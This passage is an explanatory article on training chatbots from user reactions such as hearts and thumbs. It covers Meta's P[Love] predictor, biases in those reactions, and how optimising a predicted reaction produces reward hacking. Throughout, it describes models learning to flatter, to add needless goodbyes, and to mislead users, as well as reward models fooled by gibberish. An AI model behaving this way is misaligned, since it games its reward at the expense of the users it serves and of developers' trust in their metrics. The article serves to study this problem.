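# Reward hacking when a language model is trained on user reactions, and the balancing of objectives against it

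## How a language model is trained on user reactions

Training on user reactions is a way to improve a chatbot by adjusting its underlying language model to write more of what users respond well to. The company that runs the chatbot collects reactions such as a heart under a reply, a thumbs-down or an annoyed correction. Meta, OpenAI and the programming-tool maker Cursor have all described doing this with products in daily use. The method is a branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that turned raw language models into usable assistants in the early 2020s. Its main hazard is that a model can become very good at getting favorable reactions without becoming more useful to the people who give them.

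### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. The model can therefore be treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible reply y, given a conversation x. In reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning that works by trial and reward, such a rule is called a "policy". Training the policy changes the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that some replies become more probable and others less.

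The replies first have to be graded, and there are too many for any staff to read. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that a training run often goes through thousands or even millions of batches. Developers therefore build a second model, the reward model, which takes a conversation x and a reply y and returns a single number r(x, y), the reward.

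OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the policy receives a prompt and writes several replies, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. In Lambert's formulation, each update multiplies the direction in which the parameters must move to make a given reply more probable by a number for how good that reply was. Several common algorithms calculate this number by comparing the reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. If four replies score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.4. The last reply counts as +0.4, so the update makes it more likely. The others count as −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the update makes them less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever earns a high score, and the updates contain no information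 about why the score was high.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

A reward model learns from human judgments, which traditionally come from paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. Every pair of replies in a ranking counts as one comparison, so a ranking of nine replies provides 36 comparisons.

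From these comparisons the reward model learned to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a contractor would choose:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean that the contractor is equally likely to choose either reply, while a gap of two points means that the contractor would choose the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time. A reward model that learns from choices between replies is called a preference model. The method worked well enough that the contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

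Annotation is slow and expensive, though. Lambert puts a small contract for comparison data at around 500,000 dollars, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and an instruction document full of corner cases. Even the carefully selected InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Annotators also judge answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the prompt may mistake what its author wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that annotators who follow guidelines express the preferences that researchers have defined, while everyday users may have other priorities.

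Users know what they wanted, but they have not been trained or told what to look for, they usually see one reply where an annotator sees several, and they give a reason only if they feel like it. Most of the time they do not react at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) includes this difficulty in its definition of the problem, in which a copy, a like or a share occurs only when the user both approves of the reply and bothers to act. A missing like can therefore mean that the answer was poor or that a satisfied user did not react.

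### The reactions companies collect

Hearts and thumbs are the obvious signals to train on, because users press them on purpose and it is fairly clear whether they mean approval or disapproval. Other signals come from users' ordinary behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with five signals from people chatting with AI characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Han and colleagues add the sentiment of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day.

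In programming tools, a company can track what happens to the model's code after the user receives it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report how often edits by Cursor's model persist in the user's codebase and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. A company can learn much more from such a follow-up than from a feedback button, because the user may identify the fault, such as a program that crashed or a long answer to a yes-or-no question.

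*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. The method shows the model the user's follow-up, computes how probable each token of the original reply would have been given that follow-up, and trains the model towards these revised probabilities. Training on 14,000 logged conversations gave modest gains on most of the paper's tests of instruction-following and general quality, with a slight loss for one small model on mathematics and coding. A company can therefore train a model on user reactions without turning them into a score, although the production systems at Meta, OpenAI and Cursor do use scores.

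These signals appeal to companies partly because they need no paid annotators. Any single reaction may be rare, but a popular product handles millions of exchanges, so the total is large. Kleine Buening and colleagues count conversations with users among the most abundant data that language models produce, and note that developers typically throw them away. The signals also come from the people the product serves, in the situations where they use it. This matters to Jackson and colleagues because a training environment can imitate a computer much more faithfully than it can imitate the person using it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, goes further and argues that future models must learn from natural interaction if they are to keep improving. The abundance of the data explains the commercial interest but does not establish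 this stronger claim.

### One turn of the loop

Logged reactions cannot grade a policy's new replies directly. During training the policy writes text that no user has ever seen, so no user has reacted to it. The usual solution is a reaction predictor, a reward model that estimates the probability that a reply would receive a given reaction. (Cursor takes a shorter route: it derives rewards from exchanges users really had with the current model, and can put out a new version about every five hours.)

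Nie and colleagues repeated the full loop many times, producing 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. Each round begins with logs of the deployed model's chats with users. The team filters these conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and caps any single character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters do not dominate.

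The team then trains the scoring models. Annotators compare replies to prompts from the logs and from internal testing, and a preference model learns from their choices. The team also trains reaction predictors, most of which predict a yes-or-no outcome in real traffic, such as whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. The label for each logged reply is 1 if the user did and 0 otherwise, and the predictor learns to output the probability of a 1.

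To update the policy, the team had candidate models write several replies to each logged prompt and kept the best-scoring reply as a training example if it cleared a threshold. The team trained the policy on these examples and then used reinforcement learning. The preference model remained the main source of reward throughout because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Han and colleagues instead included a predictor of heart reactions directly in the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

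A new version that passes offline checks goes into an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Random assignment means that differences between the groups come from the model or from chance, rather than from the kind of person who volunteers to try a new version. At Meta, each group typically received 10% of traffic, and the team read the results over one week. It tracked engagement breadth, roughly how regularly users engaged, and engagement depth, how much active users engaged. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch improved on the version before them, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The winning version goes into service, and its conversations fill the log for the next round.

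Before a launch, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These measures are similar to the signals used in training. A good result is evidence that people react more favourably to the product or use it more, but the tests were not designed to measure whether it serves them better.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A swimming school wants children to be able to swim, so it pays its instructors a bonus for every badge a child earns. This works for a while, since the simplest way to get more badges is to teach better. Then some instructors begin to hold the test at the shallow end, where a child can push off from the bottom, and children earn more badges even though no more of them could cross a deep pool.

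The badge is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the school wants. The shallow-end test is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the purpose it stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, attributes the problem to what a measure leaves out and to its accidental features. Reward hacking does not require bad intent. An instructor may sincerely think the shallow end is kinder to nervous children, and a policy can learn to hack its reward without any intention, because its update rule favours high scores.

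Developers use proxies because true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026), and because nobody has a formula for truthfulness or safety. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. It proves that, when all policies that may choose at random are allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a model can learn nothing from a constant reward. Even a cleverly chosen proxy therefore cannot be safe against every possible policy, though the theorem does not show how often hacking will happen or how much harm it will do.

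A company that trains a language model on user reactions relies on two proxies. It wants to serve the user well, but it records a heart or a thumbs-up, which Han and colleagues describe as a practical proxy for satisfaction. It then trains the policy on a predictor's estimate of that reaction. A reply can score highly because the predictor overestimates how much users will like it, and a more accurate predictor would help with this. A reply can also score highly because users really will like it, even though it flatters or misleads them, and a more accurate predictor would not prevent that.

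Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see, had the same problem years earlier. YouTube found in 2011 that a click did not mean a person had watched the video, since the title or thumbnail could be misleading. It added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, and views promptly fell by 20%. Later it added surveys and a model to predict the answers of viewers who had not filled one in. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for 806 users. The ranking showed them angrier and more partisan tweets, and they did not prefer the political tweets it picked to those in the chronological feed. A language model can be fitted to the measure more closely than a recommender can, because training can shape every word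 it writes, while a recommender has to choose among items other people have made.

This leaves two questions for a company that trains on reactions. Why does the training go wrong even when the predictor forecasts reactions well? How much of the damage can the company prevent by balancing the predicted reaction against other objectives, setting limits that no score can override, keeping the policy close to its starting point, or repairing the predictor as it finds faults?

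## What a heart or a thumbs-up measures, and what a predictor learns from it

Hearts and thumbs have four properties that make them hard to learn from. They are sparse. Han and colleagues put the rate of hearts at about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They are binary, so a reply the user loved counts the same as one they mildly liked. They are noisy, because two users with the same opinion of a reply may leave different labels if one of them is in a hurry or presses the wrong icon. They are also unpaired, because a user reacts to a single reply, whereas an annotator compares two replies to the same prompt. Nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

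Users' follow-up messages are less sparse, but they need interpreting. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand, some of them from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of users' messages at later turns. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for clarification as negative feedback. Automatic labelling also adds errors. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback that the human annotators had marked.

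### Random noise and systematic bias

Noise in the labels is random when the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the kind of reply, and random noise averages out over many messages. If users heart some kind of reply at a true rate p, the rate in a sample of n messages typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 messages contains about ten hearts, and the typical error is about a third of the rate. With a million messages, the error falls to about 3% of the rate.

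Nie and colleagues found the same thing in a reward model, using paid annotators rather than users. Three annotators independently judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. One preference model was trained only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, with one of the three verdicts drawn at random as the label. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the two models picked the right reply 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. The noisier training set was larger because it kept the disputed pairs. User data similarly provides many more examples, each of them less informative. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

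Systematic bias is an error in the same direction for a particular kind of reply. More data with the same bias only teaches the predictor to reproduce it more exactly. Training the policy then amplifies the bias, because every update favours the kind of reply that the predictor overrates.

A very small number of biased labels can distort a reward model. Peng and colleagues built one from 186,000 replies in WildChat, each labelled by how the user responded. Users often complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request, and about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, came from such complaints. With those labels left in, a reward model with 4 billion parameters chose the refusal in only 28.5% of test cases where refusing was right, while random guessing would give 50%. With the labels corrected, it chose the refusal in 90.4%. The correction overshot somewhat, as accuracy on harmless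 requests, where the helpful reply was right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The 572 errors did so much damage because they all concerned one kind of reply; the same number scattered at random over the data set would hardly have mattered.

### Why a missing reaction is not a dislike

Because a heart takes both approval and the effort to react, its probability is a product:

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, given that they like it).

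Suppose 70% of a chatbot's replies please the user and one reply in a thousand receives a heart. Out of 1,000 replies, the one with a heart is labeled 1 and the other 999 are labeled 0. Of those 999, 699 pleased the user, so most of the 0 labels come from satisfied users who didn't react.

A predictor trained on these labels learns the probability that a user likes a response multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it reacts, and it cannot separate the two. If 80% of users like a recipe and one in 2,000 of those users reacts with a heart, the recipe's heart rate is 0.04%. If 60% like a warm goodbye and one in 200 of those users reacts, the goodbye's heart rate is 0.3%. An accurate predictor will score the goodbye more than seven times as high, even though fewer people liked it.

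When users can give a thumbs-down as well as a thumbs-up, each label expresses an opinion, but the results still depend on who chooses to rate. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. If a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users and dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate it, only 29% of the ratings will be positive. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated sparse ratings on a public data set, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. They varied how strongly the willingness to rate depended on satisfaction, and the plain average of the ratings missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points.

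Collecting more ratings would not have helped. A positive share of 29% could come from a chatbot that satisfies 80% of users, if most of the satisfied ones stay silent, or from one that satisfies 29%, if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. To tell these apart, an analyst needs outside information about how willing each group is to rate. When Morandi and Viswanathan supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, their statistical correction came within 4 to 13 points of the truth. Without such figures, the versions they tried missed by 22 to 33 points.

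### Who reacts, and to what

Users who react are not a random sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, warn that feedback data may underrepresent people with limited digital literacy or access. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and concluded that the feedback buttons encourage simple, frequent comments on the chatbot's performance. More than three quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men, but the survey recruited partly through forums for enthusiasts, so these shares do not show who leaves feedback in general.

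Praise also depends on what the user was after. In LMSYS, one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, people come to compare chatbots, and the prompts that drew praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and who praised it when it complied. In WildChat, where people bring everyday tasks, the prompts that drew praise were the best of all, and users seemed to be praising good answers to demanding questions. Praise can therefore be a good training signal in one product and a harmful one in another.

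A rating also reflects only what the user knows and feels at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for replies that might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this, and in those where they had visibly come to believe something false. They did so much less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody could observe how the same users would have rated different replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single reply.

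Researchers disagree about how much useful information is left. Liu and colleagues trained two small models towards replies that users had praised and away from replies they had criticised. When the training data came from the LMSYS conversations, one model improved slightly on both benchmarks, while the other did not change on the easier one and got worse on the harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the usual way of measuring improvement is at fault. They asked models to revise a criticised reply with and without seeing the user's comment. In real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. But when only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of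 the time.

Their measure of a fix agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations, though it agreed well on artificial ones, where the comments also helped. So the case for written feedback is fairly strong, but it doesn't apply to hearts, which can't name the fault as a comment can. Even among written comments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% asked for something that would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question. The rest expressed one person's wishes, such as asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan after receiving it.

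### How Meta built a predictor of hearts

The most fully documented reaction predictor is P[Love], which Han and colleagues trained at Meta on heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot leave a heart by pressing and holding a message and choosing the icon. Hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly.

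The team assembled one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. At the natural rate, a million examples would include only about 1,000 hearts, so the team oversampled hearted replies until they made up 10% of the data. It then took Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, and replaced the part that outputs the next token with one that outputs a single probability.

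Training minimised the binary cross-entropy, a penalty for each example of

−[s · ln p + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)],

where s is the label and p is the predicted probability of a heart. For a reply that did receive a heart, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30. Now take a large group of replies that the predictor cannot tell apart, one in ten of which has a heart. The average penalty for the group is lowest when the prediction is exactly 0.1. The loss therefore pushes the predictor towards the frequency of hearts in the training data, which is why it can learn from users who disagree with one another.

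That frequency is not the one in real traffic, because the team had oversampled hearts. The size of the distortion is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, in real traffic, and 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, in the training data. Oversampling inflated the odds by a factor of 999/9 = 111. Provided that the team sampled at random within the hearted and the unhearted messages, a predicted probability q corresponds to a real probability of

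q / (q + 111 × (1 − q)).

When P[Love] predicts 50%, the odds of a heart are even in the training data but 1 to 111 in real traffic, a probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to the ordinary rate of 0.1%, and a prediction of 90% to only 7.5%. Raw P[Love] scores are therefore far higher than real heart rates. Meta's baseline model had an average score of 0.022 on a fixed set of prompts, about 22 times the share of its messages that received hearts in live use.

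The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so it makes no difference when a developer only wants to pick the best of several replies to one prompt. It matters when someone reads the score as a forecast or adds it to another reward. Raw score increases from 10% to 50% and from 50% to 90% look equal, but they correspond to increases of 0.8 and 6.6 percentage points in the actual share of replies that get a heart.

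### What the tests of P[Love] establish

Han and colleagues first tested the predictor on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. It reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.85, which means it scores a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one 85% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

AUROC does not depend on how rare hearts are, which makes it convenient for comparing predictors but easy to misread. An AUROC of about 0.85 allows a cut-off score that catches 77% of hearted replies and wrongly flags 23% of the rest. If 1,000 of a million replies received hearts, this cut-off would flag 770 of them, along with roughly 230,000 replies that did not. Only about one in 300 flagged replies would have a heart.

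The test also compared replies from different conversations, whereas training the policy requires comparing replies to the same prompt. Much of the predictor's 0.85 could come from separating companionship chats, which attract more hearts, from questions about spreadsheets, even if the predictor were poor at telling which of two replies is better. Han and colleagues examined a related concern, that unpaired labels might be a poor basis for ranking replies. They took a public data set from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen between two replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies lost only about 3% in accuracy at picking the preferred reply, compared with one trained on the pairs in the standard way, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

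The result is encouraging, but the set-up removed the hardest part of the problem, which is that in real traffic the topic of a conversation can help to predict whether a reply is labelled 1 or 0. The team kept one reply at random from each pair, so both labels were equally likely for every prompt and topic could not help. The 3% is therefore the loss from giving up the pairs when topic doesn't predict the label.

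The most impressive figure is a correlation of 0.95 between a model's average P[Love] score and the change in the rate of heart reactions that A/B tests had recorded for it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a line. Han and colleagues calculated the figure from ten successive versions of the chatbot's model, each of which answered the same 10,000 prompts. With only ten points, luck could have played some part, but the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even the lower end is high. They conclude that Meta can use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to stop a release that would lower the rate of heart reactions.

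None of those ten models had been directly optimised for hearts. They differed for other reasons, and when one scored higher it was usually because users did like its replies more. Once training selects replies because P[Love] scores them highly, it also selects replies that P[Love] overrates, which may have been rare in all ten models. The 0.95 figure therefore supports using the predictor to gauge models built for other purposes, but does not show that it will stay accurate for a model trained to raise its score.

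Han and colleagues also checked whether P[Love] gave higher scores to longer replies, since length is one of the easiest things for a policy to change. The correlation between score and length was 0.10, so length accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. A policy therefore can't gain much by writing longer replies, but it might by saying goodbye, which was twice as common in hearted messages as in messages overall.

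The predictor had two more serious weaknesses. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the team thought it useful mainly for improving tone and style. People give hearts to answers that seem correct to them, which can include confident mistakes. P[Love] also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being turned down, and removing such examples from the training data helped only marginally. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in their data and were about as common before criticism as before praise, so refusals cannot explain most negative feedback. But they can do harm even when they are rare, as the 572 labels in *WildReward* showed.

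### Hearts and returning users

Meta chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active again between days 8 and 14. They used a logistic regression, a model in which each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. A first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 1.08 times the odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 1.05 times the odds for thumbs-up and 0.93 times for thumbs-down. If 20% of users normally return, the odds are 0.25, and multiplying them by 1.08 gives a return rate of about 21.3%.

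These ratios describe which users come back, but they do not show that replies which attract more hearts make people return. Someone who enjoys chatbots or wants companionship, which is where hearts cluster, may both leave hearts and come back, whatever the replies are like. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often they generated images, among other things, but controls for activity do not capture a person's temperament or reasons for using the product. To establish a cause, Meta would need to A/B test models that attract more or fewer hearts and compare the share of users who return.

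Even if the effect is causal, it is small. The odds ratio is 1.08 per ten percentage points, and ten points is a hundred times the average heart rate. The largest increase in hearts that Han and colleagues achieved by training was 28%, from a rate of 0.1% to 0.128%, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The regression mostly reflects the difference between people who leave hearts freely and people who never do, and training a policy on hearts does not change which group a person belongs to.

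### Four biases in predictors of user behaviour

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the predictors they trained on people's chats with AI characters. They concluded that these biases made the predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Feedback often arrives late. For example, a user asks for help with a trip, and the chatbot asks about the budget. The user answers, receives an itinerary and gives it a thumbs-up. The budget question made the itinerary useful, but it has no reaction attached to it in the data. Predictors trained on such data favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

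Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where the chatbot is likely to thank the user, compliment them or wish them good night. The user may be rating the whole conversation, but the label is attached to the last message, so the predictor learns to associate approval with flattering goodbyes.

The ratio of positive to negative labels differs widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can lower its average error just by recognising the use and outputting the usual ratio for it. It then looks accurate on a mixed test set even if it has learned little about quality.

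The predictors also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who is already happy is more likely to approve of the next message. Earlier signs of satisfaction therefore help predict a thumbs-up, but they are weak evidence of whether the latest reply deserved one.

These biases affect training differently. When an algorithm compares several replies to one prompt and subtracts their average score, a bonus for a cheerful conversation or a popular use cancels out, because the predictor adds it equally to every reply. The same bonus matters when a developer compares scores across conversations. If the developer keeps only replies that score above a fixed threshold as training examples, for instance, those examples will come disproportionately from uses where people give thumbs-ups more readily. A bonus for long answers or flattering farewells affects training in both cases,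 because it raises some replies to a prompt above others, and every update can move the policy towards such replies.

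## Why a good predictor becomes a poor target

P[Love] predicted live hearts well for models that had not been trained on it. But training a model on P[Love] favors the replies with the highest scores, which are the ones a predictor is most likely to overrate.

### How selection picks up error

A predictor's score is correlated with what the company wants, so raising the score tends to bring more of it. But the score also contains error, so training on it favours replies that the predictor overrates as well as replies that are good. Where an overrated reply is easier to produce than a good one, the policy learns to produce the overrated one first.

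The effect is easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues used it with N = 4 when they trained Meta's chatbot on hearts. Suppose that each reply's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 1.03 × √2 ≈ 1.46 above the mean. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead. On average, the chosen reply is therefore 0.73 standard deviations better than the mean reply, and its score is too high by the same amount.

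A developer who took the scores at face value would therefore expect twice the improvement that users get. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When value and error are independent and normal, the real share of a score's lead is

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the error has three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of the lead in score reflects higher value. Error of this kind wastes effort but never makes selection harmful, because the average value keeps rising with the score. In the example above, choosing from 1,000 replies instead of four would raise the gain in value from 0.73 to 2.29.

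P[Love]'s correlation of 0.95 with live hearts is weak evidence about errors of this kind, because it compares averages over 10,000 prompts, and errors that are independent from one reply to the next largely cancel out in such averages. They don't cancel out in best-of-N sampling, which compares single replies.

The last step, that the policy first learns the errors that are easiest to exploit, depends on how training works. An update can only reinforce something the policy already writes occasionally. Many of its replies end cheerfully, but few contain the right answer to a hard question. A cheerful ending may also raise the score on almost any prompt, so many batches reinforce it, while a better grasp of Portuguese tax law helps on very few prompts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the term "survivor features" for simple traits, such as length or deference, that still affect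 the score after a reward model has reduced many criteria to one number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some evidence, finding that smaller models, and models that training had moved only a little from their starting point, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

### Systematic errors and rare extremes

The result changes when the predictor overrates one recognisable kind of reply. In the example above, suppose that 1% of the policy's replies are needless goodbyes. Each goodbye is worth one standard deviation less than the average ordinary reply, yet the predictor scores it above every ordinary reply. Whenever the N candidates include a goodbye, a goodbye gets the highest score and is selected.

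| Replies drawn (N) | Gain in value without the flaw | Chance that a goodbye wins | Gain in value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.02 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 99% | −0.98 |

With four candidates the flaw hardly matters, and with 16 the results are better still. With 100 the whole gain is gone, and with 500 almost every chosen reply is a goodbye, even though the predictor is the same in every row. Testing the predictor's accuracy on the policy's ordinary output would barely reveal the flaw, since it affects one reply in a hundred. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result without drawing 500 replies at once, because each update makes goodbyes more common, so the next batch contains more of them.

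Errors without any such pattern can also defeat selection if a few of them are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of a reply's value and an independent error with a much heavier tail. It proves that as a developer raises the score a reply must reach, the average value of the replies that pass falls back to the average for all replies, because an extreme score is then almost always the result of an extreme error. If the error is still independent of value but has a sufficiently light tail, the average value rises without limit, as long as value itself has no ceiling. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

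Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad family of distributions, the largest of n draws grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution and below 1 for heavy tails. Going from 4 draws to 1,000 multiplies ln n by about 5, so this limit roughly doubles at θ = 2 but grows about 25-fold at θ = 0.5. If value has normal tails and error has heavy ones, error soon makes up nearly all of the highest score.

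Real reward models may not fail this badly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A reaction predictor that outputs a probability is bounded, since its score cannot exceed 1. The failure in the table can still occur, because it requires only that goodbyes score somewhat higher than everything else. The reassuring result for light tails also assumes that error is independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption.

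Sampling also doesn't show what a deliberate search can find. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for high-scoring nonsense. A reward model that led a public ranking gave this nonsense an average of 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens.

### The over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means continuing to train after higher proxy scores stop bringing better results. Gao and colleagues measured this in a classic 2022 study. Asking people to grade the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which the team used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies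 and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy π₀:

KL = the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's replies.

A KL of zero means that the policy has not changed. For best-of-N sampling the usual formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

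- best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly errors reduce that improvement as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the proxy and the method, and the team estimated them from the data. The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to that point, where its slope would be infinite.

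Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, if quality peaks at a KL of 4, for instance, it returns to its starting level at a KL of 16 under the best-of-N formula and about 30 under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

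Random noise in the proxy can explain why quality rises more slowly, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise more, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's.

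A preference model that is accurate on one month's conversations can be much less accurate on the next month's. Nie and colleagues trained one of Meta's preference models on annotators' choices up to a batch from September 2024. On one kind of test pair, it picked the annotators' choice 72.5% of the time in the September batch but only 57.2% of the time in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. After the team added October's data, the October figure rose to 72.1%. The batches differed in more than the policy that wrote the replies, so changes in the policy may not account for the whole drop.

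### What later work has added

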